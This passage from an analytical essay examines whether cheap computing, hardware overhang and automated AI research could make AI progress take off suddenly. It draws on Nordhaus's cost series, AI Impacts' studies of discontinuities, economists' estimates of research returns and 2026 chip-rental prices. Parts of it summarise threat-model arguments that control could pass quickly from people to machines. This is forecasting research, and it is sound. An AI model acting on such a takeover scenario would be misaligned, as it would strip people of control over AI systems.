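A fall in price also doesn't improve the chips a company already owns. Suppose that a company's purchases normally increase its computing by half each year. If the price falls tenfold and the company spends the same amount, it buys five times its old stock and ends up with six times as much computing, not ten. It also has to power the new chips. Unless they use less electricity for each operation, ten times as much computing needs ten times as much power, and a fall in chip prices doesn't make electricity cheaper.

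Computing prices can fall faster if demand for existing chips collapses outside AI. AI developers can then rent the idle machines through cloud services without waiting for new hardware. That would give AI a larger share of the world's computing, but it wouldn't increase the total.

A fall in the cost of computing may also change budgets. Bostrom's 1998 paper quotes Moravec's explanation of why AI had seemed to stagnate for decades. Computing per dollar rose rapidly, but researchers' budgets for computers fell just as fast, so their machines stayed at about one million instructions per second. Researchers had access to $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, but used $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s, and personal computers costing a few thousand dollars by the 1990s. Once budgets had stopped falling, speeds rose from 10 million instructions per second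 in 1993 to over 100 million in 1997. Cheaper computing can also raise budgets if it makes AI useful enough to attract more money.

### Hardware overhang

The best-known argument about cheap computing applies even if prices fall only at their usual pace. If the software for human-level AI proves very hard to write, then by the time someone writes it, there may already be enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. Bostrom calls this a hardware overhang. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) give hardware overhang and recursive self-improvement as two reasons why control of the future could pass quite suddenly from people to machines. They expect that AI systems could soon outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times faster. Salamon (2011) had made a similar point about speed, and noted that most AI researchers at the time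 suspected that software was the bottleneck.

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg tried to work out when an overhang is likely. They examined the argument that cheap hardware as powerful as the human brain would lead to human-level software within two decades, and so to human-level AI before 2060. Sandberg's summary of their work compares two possibilities. If hardware is the limit, researchers build human-level AI as soon as they can afford to, on about the largest computer they can pay for. Little computing is left for more copies, so an intelligence explosion can at first go only as fast as hardware grows. If software is the limit, hardware has kept improving long after it was good enough for human-level AI, and the take-off can be sudden.

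Suppose that one copy of a human-level AI needs a computer costing $1 billion, and that no project can spend more. If the software is ready then, the project can run one copy. If the software takes another twenty years and price-performance keeps growing at its usual rate, the project can run more than 3,000 copies for the same money.

Sandberg concludes that it is hard to argue coherently for AI that comes late but takes off smoothly. This is a problem for forecasts like Shanahan's, because if hard software problems delay human-level AI for 180 years while computing keeps getting cheaper, the overhang at the end could be enormous. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of a later chapter of Bostrom's book, points out that cheaper computing may also shorten the delay, because developers with more of it can use brute force and need less understanding.

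Part of Shulman and Sandberg's argument for a software limit now looks weak. Sandberg noted that hardware had increased a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not become nearly that much more intelligent. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 shows that extra computing can matter a great deal once researchers have software that can use it. The hardware-limited scenario has changed too, because a developer who used every available chip to train a system could still run a great many copies of it afterwards.

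### Whether cheap hardware would already be in use

The research group AI Impacts doubts that an overhang would cause a sudden jump. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities), it measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. For example, computer chess had a discontinuity of slightly more than five years in 2007. Discontinuities of more than ten years are rare in technology, so AI Impacts looks for reasons why AGI might be an exception.

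One proposed reason to expect a discontinuity is that developers can copy an AI system cheaply. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it only replaces a slightly worse audio player. Similarly, the first human-level AI would probably replace systems that were almost as good and already running on the same computers. Copying can amplify a discontinuity with another cause, but it is hard to see how it could create one. AI Impacts gives the same answer to the argument that chips used for training could afterwards run huge numbers of copies, though it is less sure it has understood the strongest form of that argument.

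A related argument from evolution is that a modest increase in computing might make AI disproportionately more capable, since the human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's but people have achieved vastly more. AI Impacts objects that evolution wasn't selecting for the things people are now good at, and that people may owe their success more to language and shared inventions than to individual intelligence. It also argues that if extra hardware were cheap and brought such large gains, developers would already be using huge amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of AI. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier discussion in the same reading group, made this objection to Bostrom's chapter and added that an overhang would happen only once anyway.

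A technology can become much more useful at a sharp threshold without a jump in value for money. In an example from AI Impacts, guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to make such a gun, and buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price. If developers expect human-level AI to be very valuable, they have a similar reason to spend heavily on computing before it arrives. AI companies' spending in the 2020s fits this pattern and leaves much less unused hardware than is assumed in the overhang argument.

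AI Impacts calls the matter an open question. Its reply works best if AI improves steadily and developers can buy as much hardware as they find useful. A sudden price fall breaks the second condition, because developers can't already be using chips they couldn't afford the day before. AI Impacts accepted that there could be a discontinuity if it suddenly became possible to get outsized results from more hardware, but knew of no particular reason to expect that without a discontinuity in something else.

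The first condition would not hold if a software breakthrough came late. Bostrom imagines that programmers miss one key insight for a long time, and that AI then leaps from below human level to far above it. The new software would replace something much worse, and it could spread quickly across existing computers. AI Impacts agrees that human-level software would have spread fast if it had appeared when the page was written, but it counts the software as the discontinuity and the hardware as an amplifier. That distinction might not matter to people living through the take-off. Bostrom and AI Impacts disagree mainly about how likely such an insight is. AI Impacts thinks it is unlikely, because large discontinuities are rare even though people have invented many simple things.

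A long halt in AI development could also create an overhang. If chipmakers kept improving chips at their usual pace during a five-year halt, price-performance would rise about 7.6-fold, and the first systems developed afterwards could use the whole gain at once. The overhang would be smaller if the halt also reduced investment in chips, which is likely when AI developers are among the chipmakers' largest customers.

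Small projects are another exception. Bostrom notes that a program running on one personal computer could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for $1 million, while a program that fills a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing is much closer to the supercomputer case.

### Price falls caused by AI research

If human engineers find a cheaper way to make chips, C may rise only once, as in the tenfold example. But if AI systems do the research that makes chips cheaper, C rises along with A, and growth need not fade even when r is below 1.

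With λ at 0.5 and r at 0.8, software growth stays steady if computing power rises by 19% for every doubling of software efficiency, and accelerates if computing power rises by more. AI that improved both chips and software could therefore cause accelerating progress, even though progress would fade if it improved only software. Ordinary hardware progress has a weaker effect. If human engineers kept multiplying computing power by 1.5 each year, software growth would settle at about fivefold a year.

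The chip loop would still be much slower than the software loop because chips have to be manufactured. Bostrom expects superintelligent machines to cut manufacturing delays drastically, but that could help only once a take-off was well under way.

The cause of a price fall also matters for forecasting. If AI designs the cheaper chips, the fall is part of recursive self-improvement, and a forecaster who also treats it as a separate shock counts the same progress twice. A fall with an outside cause could come decades before AI can do research. Developers could then afford larger training runs and more experiments, but they would have no automated researchers to run on the new chips.

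## Estimates from past research data: diminishing returns and computing limits

Whether better software alone could keep speeding up AI research depends on r, the returns to research effort. No laboratory has yet handed all its research to AI, so nobody can measure r under those conditions. Economists instead estimate it from years in which people did the research, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew.

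### How growth rates give an estimate of r

If software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1. If effort only doubles, r is about 1.6. Comparing the two growth rates gives r as long as progress is steady, because in Jones's equation steady progress means that growth in effort exactly makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

Data from a period of steady growth determine only r, the ratio of λ (crowding) to β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). A λ of 1 with a β of 0.5 fits such data as well as a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.3, because r is 2 in both cases. But after full automation, growth would speed up more quickly in the first case, because the growth rate would then depend on the difference between the exponents λ and β.

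Ho and Whitfill applied this approach to three subfields in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an article for Epoch AI. They took existing estimates of how fast software efficiency had grown in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by counting each subfield's papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. They then searched a wide range of possible values for λ and β to find those that best fitted the two trends.

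Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% interval for language models is entirely above 1, running from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71. At face value, these estimates mean that progress would probably accelerate after full automation, though it could easily fade in two of the three subfields.

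These figures rest on very little data. Ho and Whitfill have only one average growth rate for software in each subfield, so they have to assume that progress was steady, and they call the evidence for that quite weak. The number of papers is also a rough measure of research effort. For example, language models use residual connections, shortcuts between a network's layers that came largely from computer vision research. Counting only papers about language leaves out that research, but counting all vision papers would include much research that never helped language models.

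Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure of research effort, based on OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. Ho and Whitfill gave computing two thirds of the weight because that was roughly its share of OpenAI's research budget. This gave an r of about 0.96. So for language models, changing the measure of effort halves the estimate and moves it below the threshold. The new measure leaves out universities, whose ideas OpenAI also uses. Their staff and computing have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r again.

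### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculated what the estimates based on papers would imply if AI did all the research. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

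Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues rounded this up to nine and added up the times:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, AI research would need only about five weeks for what takes a year at today's pace.

The calculation works only if r stays the same while software becomes about 500 times as efficient. Computing and data must also not hold research back, and every gain must take effect immediately. The last condition conflicts with Ord's point about generation time, because the ninth doubling would take only 15 days and training runs can last three months or more.

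The value of λ is doubtful too. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, and Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They hope that the ratio is more reliable than either exponent. Keeping the ratio but lowering λ to 1 lengthens the wait from 17 months to about 23, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the value of λ.

The calculation is cautious in another respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump in the research workforce that Eth and Davidson expect from full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours on research tasks. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers,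 though uncertainty about tokens means the number could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million. This estimate assumes that AI with an expert's skill would need no more computing power to run than present systems.

Both the estimates and the calculation also apply Jones's equation to conditions far from those it was written for. Jones wrote it for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas automation could multiply the research workforce a thousandfold. The equation implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and would have to make some discoveries in sequence.

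### When labour grows and computing does not

AI experiments usually involve training a model, so research needs computing power as well as labour. The estimates of r come from a period when both grew together, so they would be too high for a software intelligence explosion, in which only labour would grow.

Ho and Whitfill give a simple correction. If computing contributes two thirds of research effort and stays fixed, only the remaining third responds to more labour, so r falls to a third of its former value. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low to sustain the explosion. But this correction treats computing and labour as neither substitutes nor complements. Tadepalli's model allows for the full range of possibilities through σ, the elasticity of substitution. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

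Suppose that automation multiplies research labour by 100 while computing stays the same, and that the two inputs have equal weight at the start. In the standard formula, with K for computing and L for labour, both starting at 1, research effort is

(½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 times | none |
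| 1 (in between) | 10 times | none |
| 0.5 (complements) | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 (perfect complements) | no change | no change |

If researchers and computing are substitutes, the new researchers can make up for scarce computing by choosing experiments more carefully and designing them better, but if the two are strong complements, most of the new researchers will have to wait for computing to become available.

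Complements don't rule out a large acceleration, however. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case in which σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast, which is the maximum possible in that case.

### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, most of them from the first two. Their method relies on prices. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace staff with computing will buy much more computing per employee, and a company that can't will hardly change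 the mix. In their equation,

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

K is research computing, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of computing (in this equation only). A steeper line through the data means a higher σ.

Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of their model. The baseline version counts the total amount of research computing. It gives an estimate for σ of 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes. The other version counts the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training run. If the largest run and the company's research computing both grow tenfold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. In this version, the estimate for σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and labour perfect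 complements.

The versions give different results because they use different prices. Over the decade, the companies shifted spending from staff towards computing. The baseline version uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell sharply relative to wages, so the companies seem to have bought more computing because it was cheaper. The other version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper. In that version, the companies kept paying for these experiments despite the rising price because they couldn't do without them.

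Under the baseline estimate, an explosion is possible if r is above 1, as in the earlier models. Under the other estimate, an explosion would require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. More efficient software doesn't remove the obstacle either. It reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality, but it improves the largest training run by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

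The estimates rest on uncertain data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The 2024 ratio is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimates if it were the same every year, but nobody knows whether it is. The staff numbers also include people who do no research.

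Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with other choices of data. Leaving out 2024, or using only DeepMind, made little difference. Using only observations from 2020 onwards lowered the baseline σ to 1.49. Calculating the price of computing another way lowered it to 0.89, which they describe as qualitatively similar. That value is below the threshold of 1, though its margin of error includes 1. In the earlier example, a σ of 0.89 would mean that a hundredfold increase in labour raised research effort about sevenfold, and that no increase in labour could raise it more than roughly 300-fold.

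If the baseline version were right, adding the size of the training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but doing so lowered it from 2.58 to −0.10, which is evidence against that version. However, training runs grew so steadily that such a small sample can hardly separate their effect from everything else that changed over the decade. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions.

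Direct arguments about experiments are also inconclusive. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, which is a reason to test on models close to the largest size. But researchers have long predicted the performance of large models from much smaller ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu show that this ratio doesn't affect their result as long as it stays constant. To change the result, researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, so that the necessary size kept shrinking relative to the largest model.

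### How much past progress depended on scale

Another approach is to ask which discoveries made AI software more efficient, and whether they would have helped without larger computers. By an earlier estimate, pre-training (the main training run of a language model) became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tried to reproduce this figure. They removed important innovations from small models to see how much worse the models became. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. From other published work, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested accounted for less than another tenfold. That leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

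Much of the missing gain appears only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one and about 77-fold at the amounts of computing in use in 2017. Other changes, such as a better method for adjusting a network during training, gave about the same gain at every size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives an extreme hypothetical example, an algorithm that doubles efficiency in a small training run and raises it a thousandfold in a run ten billion times as large.

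If most past gains depended on increasing scale, estimates of r based on them are too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites figures from Gundlach and colleagues in which pre-training efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort tripled each year, r would be 0.83 at the frontier and 0.37 at small scale. Davidson found a similar gap in older work on image recognition. OpenAI, measuring at a fixed level of ability, found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI estimated that it doubled every nine months. These figures leave out improvements after pre-training, which might depend less on scale.

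One commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the study, argues that small-scale comparisons can underestimate mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. The commenter says that each design needs its own best amount of training text to show its full advantage.

A more basic objection to reading these results as a limit on AI researchers is that people may have found algorithms for large computers because they expected to have large computers. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme model of dependence on scale, in which ability is A × T, where T is training computing, but any A above T is wasted. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases ability from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising it further achieves nothing. Past data could have come from a world like that, or from one in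 which researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that suit small computers. Had computing stopped growing, they would have had good reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips would have the same incentive, and past data can't be used to estimate how much they would find.

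Training data raises the same difficulty, because part of what looks like better algorithms may be better data. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the results. This is partly true of AI research, where a system can test a change and see whether training gets faster. Checking results in biology may require slow laboratory work, so automated AI research could accelerate while other sciences lagged behind.

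### How strong the feedback is now

All the estimates so far concern research that AI has fully automated. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists ask whether AI already helps research enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or computing. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

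On past data, doubling software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year. For progress to accelerate, a 4.5-point gain must therefore at least double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the summer of 2026, so effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold to meet that threshold. The company's engineers reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that estimate is very likely too high, though they expect the gain per point to be rising.

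The comparison depends heavily on the assumed pace of software progress. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess for software as a whole, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which the reported 9% would already exceed. If efficiency has only doubled each year, the threshold rises to 24%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

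AI labour may also run into diminishing returns faster than human labour. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but nearly stopped making progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain and kept finding improvements. The agents' results came from a single run, so they are weak evidence about later systems, but they show why an r estimated from human research may be wrong for automated research.

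Gains may also come in spurts because of bottlenecks like the one Thorstad describes, where the gains from improving some steps of training are soon limited by the steps that AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by treating self-improvement like an epidemic. A gain in AI's research ability makes later research more productive, but some of that benefit is lost in testing and deployment, and further progress becomes harder. The reproduction number is the benefit that survives divided by the increase in difficulty. When this number is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next round of development, and when it is below 1, the effect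 dies away.

The reproduction number can't be read off a graph of progress, because a company that spends heavily may advance fast with a number below 1, and one that has just passed 1 may show no visible change. The length of the development cycle also limits how fast gains can grow. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, an initial gain can grow at most fourfold a year, however much research the company does in each cycle.

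Burtsev adds a reason to be careful with data from single companies. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates across the industry even though neither company could sustain the acceleration alone. Burtsev's simulations range from a modest speed-up to a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence in under six months, but the strength of the feedback in each is an assumption, and existing data don't show how strong it is.

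### An experiment to separate the two versions

More data of the same kind would not be enough to determine whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models, because staff, computing and training runs have all grown together. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing and measuring how much they improve the software. Cunningham and colleagues would also randomly vary the amount of labour. Because this is expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of people. Companies could use an even cheaper method and ask their managers how much faster the company would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

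But doubling an input may reveal little about σ. In the example with equal weights, twice the labour raises research effort by 41% if σ is 1 and by 33% if σ is 0.5, a difference that would be hard to detect. A hundred times the labour raises it tenfold if σ is 1 but only about twofold if σ is 0.5. A company could not hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could give one team a hundred times as much AI labour as another.

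To distinguish between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, the trial would also have to vary the size of the model the teams are trying to improve. Some teams would work on a small model and others on one that takes a hundred times as much computing to train, with the same labour and computing for both groups. If both made similar progress, the baseline version would be the better guide. If progress on the large model was far slower, and extra AI labour did little to help, computing would be a serious bottleneck. The teams would have to test their improvements at full size, and Ho and Whitfill note that very few organisations have enough computing for that.

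## The record of computing costs and of sudden technological jumps

If computing limits automated research, AI progress depends heavily on the price of computing. Records of computing prices go back to the nineteenth century, so they can show whether prices have ever fallen suddenly or only steadily.

### Computing per dollar since the nineteenth century

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compiled the longest series of computing costs, covering 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus measures speed relative to a person with pencil and paper, who can add two five-digit numbers in about seven seconds and multiply them in 80. The cost of a calculation includes the machine and its running costs, adjusted for inflation.

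Computers from different eras are hard to compare because they do different jobs. Nordhaus rated the earliest machines by how fast they added, those of the mid-twentieth century by formulas that also count memory, and modern ones by sets of test programs that include chess and weather models. Errors could build up when these measures are linked, so a colleague checked the result by timing a modern computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this direct test, the computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the 410 billion given by the linked measures.

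Progress was slow before the Second World War, when the best machines were only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), an earlier version of the study, estimates perhaps a tenfold improvement over the century before the war. From 1940 to 2001, computer power grew by an average of 55% a year. A statistical test in the later version dates the break in the trend to 1944, though it can't distinguish that year from nearby ones with much confidence.

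The table converts Nordhaus's results for each postwar period into yearly growth in computing per dollar. The row for 2011–2017 comes from AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), which tracked graphics chips (GPUs), the chips most AI runs on. The last row is Epoch AI's figure for AI chips.

| Period | Yearly growth in computing per dollar | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
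| 1945–1955 | 57% | 5.1 |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 5.4 |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 6.3 |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 10.7 |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 3.1 |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 3.8 |
| 2011–2017 | 15–26% | 10–16 |
| 2023–2025 | 49% | 5.8 |

The three sources measure different things. AI Impacts looked for the cheapest hardware on sale, while Epoch AI averages over all spending on AI chips. Some of the slowdown after 2006 may come from the change of measure, as AI Impacts suggests. Still, the rate has clearly varied a great deal. Today's pace is close to that of the 1950s and well below that of the 1990s. Nordhaus could not explain why progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s.

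Other long series give similar averages. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four of them and finds that computing per dollar has grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s when measured in simple instructions, and about every eight years when measured in arithmetic on decimal numbers. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the series reuse data that Hans Moravec collected.

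### Whether the wartime break was a jump

AI Impacts measures sudden jumps in years of progress at the old rate, which helps to distinguish them from changes in the growth rate. If a technology that had been improving by 2 units a year gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred.

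Nordhaus's figures allow a rough version of this calculation for the 1940s. The typical machine of that decade was 94 times as fast as the typical machine of 1900–1939, about 24 years earlier. That speed was between 90 and 165 years ahead of trend, depending on which part of the earlier record is used to set the trend. But early electronic computers were also very expensive, so the cost of a calculation fell only 3.6-fold, which was between 30 and 90 years ahead of trend.

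These figures use the median machine of each period rather than each new record, so we can't tell from them how sudden the change was. Estimates for machines from before 1945 also differ by up to a factor of three, nearly as much as the whole fall in cost. The evidence is therefore fairly good for a jump in speed but weak for a jump in price.

The evidence for a change in growth rate is much stronger, since costs kept falling rapidly for the rest of the century. At Nordhaus's rates, computing per dollar rose about 6,000-fold in the twenty years after 1945, whereas at the pre-war rate of around 3% a year it would have risen 1.8-fold. A forecaster in 1945 who extended the old trend would have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000, even if there had been no sudden drop in price.

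Growth is now so fast that only a very large jump would count as a discontinuity. At 3% a year, a century of progress is a 19-fold gain. At 49% a year, ten years of progress is a 54-fold gain, and a century is a gain of about 200 million billion times. A tenfold fall in the price of computing would equal less than six years of progress at the 49% rate, so it would not count as even a moderate discontinuity.

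### Three prices that can move apart

The "price of computing" can mean the price of a chip per operation it can perform, the hourly rent for that chip, or the cost of getting a given level of performance from AI. The three have recently moved in different directions, although people often treat them as one.

Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year is based on the purchase prices of 24 kinds of chip, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 66%. A single chip costs more than it used to. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016, but it is about 200 times as powerful, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much computing. Chips sold in 2025 gave 91% more computing per dollar than those sold in 2024.

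Cheaper chips account for only a small part of the recent growth in AI computing. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, computing per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, while spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data rose about 16-fold, from under $4 billion a quarter to about $60 billion.

GPU rents rose in 2026 because demand grew faster than supply. In April, Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that leading AI laboratories feared they had spent too little on computing. Some had not expected demand to grow so fast, and others had failed to secure enough power, chips or data centres. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that rents for Nvidia's H100 rose by 40%, although the chip was no longer new. It attributes the shortage to demand for Anthropic's Claude, the growing use of open models, and AI companies that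 had raised money and wanted to spend it on chips.

Rents for the newer B200 kept rising into the autumn. The rent for immediate use was 28% higher in November than in May, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news item with figures from the data company Silicon Data. Rents rose 22% on one-year contracts and 14% on two-year contracts. The smaller rises on longer contracts may mean that customers expected the shortage to ease.

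By the end of November there were signs that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in recent weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. A few days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported, citing brokers, that some start-ups were quietly trying to get rid of servers they had rented.

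However, the market indexes did not show a collapse. In December, *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the chip market, gave two estimates of the hourly rent for a B200 chip. One had risen from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months and the other from $5.52 to $6.62. The company behind the higher estimate had seen only a small, one-off dip, when new rules stopped Chinese customers from using advanced chips remotely. The head of one cloud company thought the rules might free about a gigawatt of computing, which is a lot but probably not enough to cause an extreme glut.

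The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than the price of chips. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI estimates that it drops five- to tenfold a year, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the prices of AI tokens and rented chips moved in opposite directions in 2026. Tokens must have been getting cheaper, since chip rents were rising.

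The cost of a task can fall even while chip rents rise, because that cost is the hourly rent multiplied by the hours of chip time the task takes. If better software cuts the chip time by 80% while the rent rises by 40%, the cost of the task falls by 72%.

A forecaster therefore has to choose the right price. Cheaper chips account for only about a 1.5-fold fall each year in Denain's figure, so the figure is not evidence of a collapse in the cost of computing. Most of the rest probably comes from better software, and a forecaster who counts it as cheaper hardware counts the same progress twice. The figure also applies only to abilities that AI already has, not to the first system with a new one.

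The shortage followed something like a real hardware overhang. Newman (2026) points out in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, in factories that could easily switch to AI chips. Newman estimates that the world's AI computing has grown about a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. The growth took years instead of days because the overhang consisted mainly of factories that could make AI chips rather than idle chips.

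### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts searched for discontinuities in 38 technological trends, including the heights of buildings, the brightness of lamps and the ratings of chess programs. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, found data on what each had improved, and compared every new data point with the earlier trend. They found 88 discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 equal to at least a hundred years. Many of the trends were too short or irregular for a departure from them to be strong evidence of a jump, and the researchers judged that only ten events had clearly brought more than a century of progress at once.

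| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
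| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

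None of the ten was a fall in price. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes several cases in which AI Impacts looked at costs. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion than conventional ones. The price of books seems to have dropped sharply after the invention of printing, but it had dropped about as much not long before, probably when paper replaced parchment. AI Impacts also looked for jumps in the cost of ginning cotton and treating syphilis, and found no clear ones.

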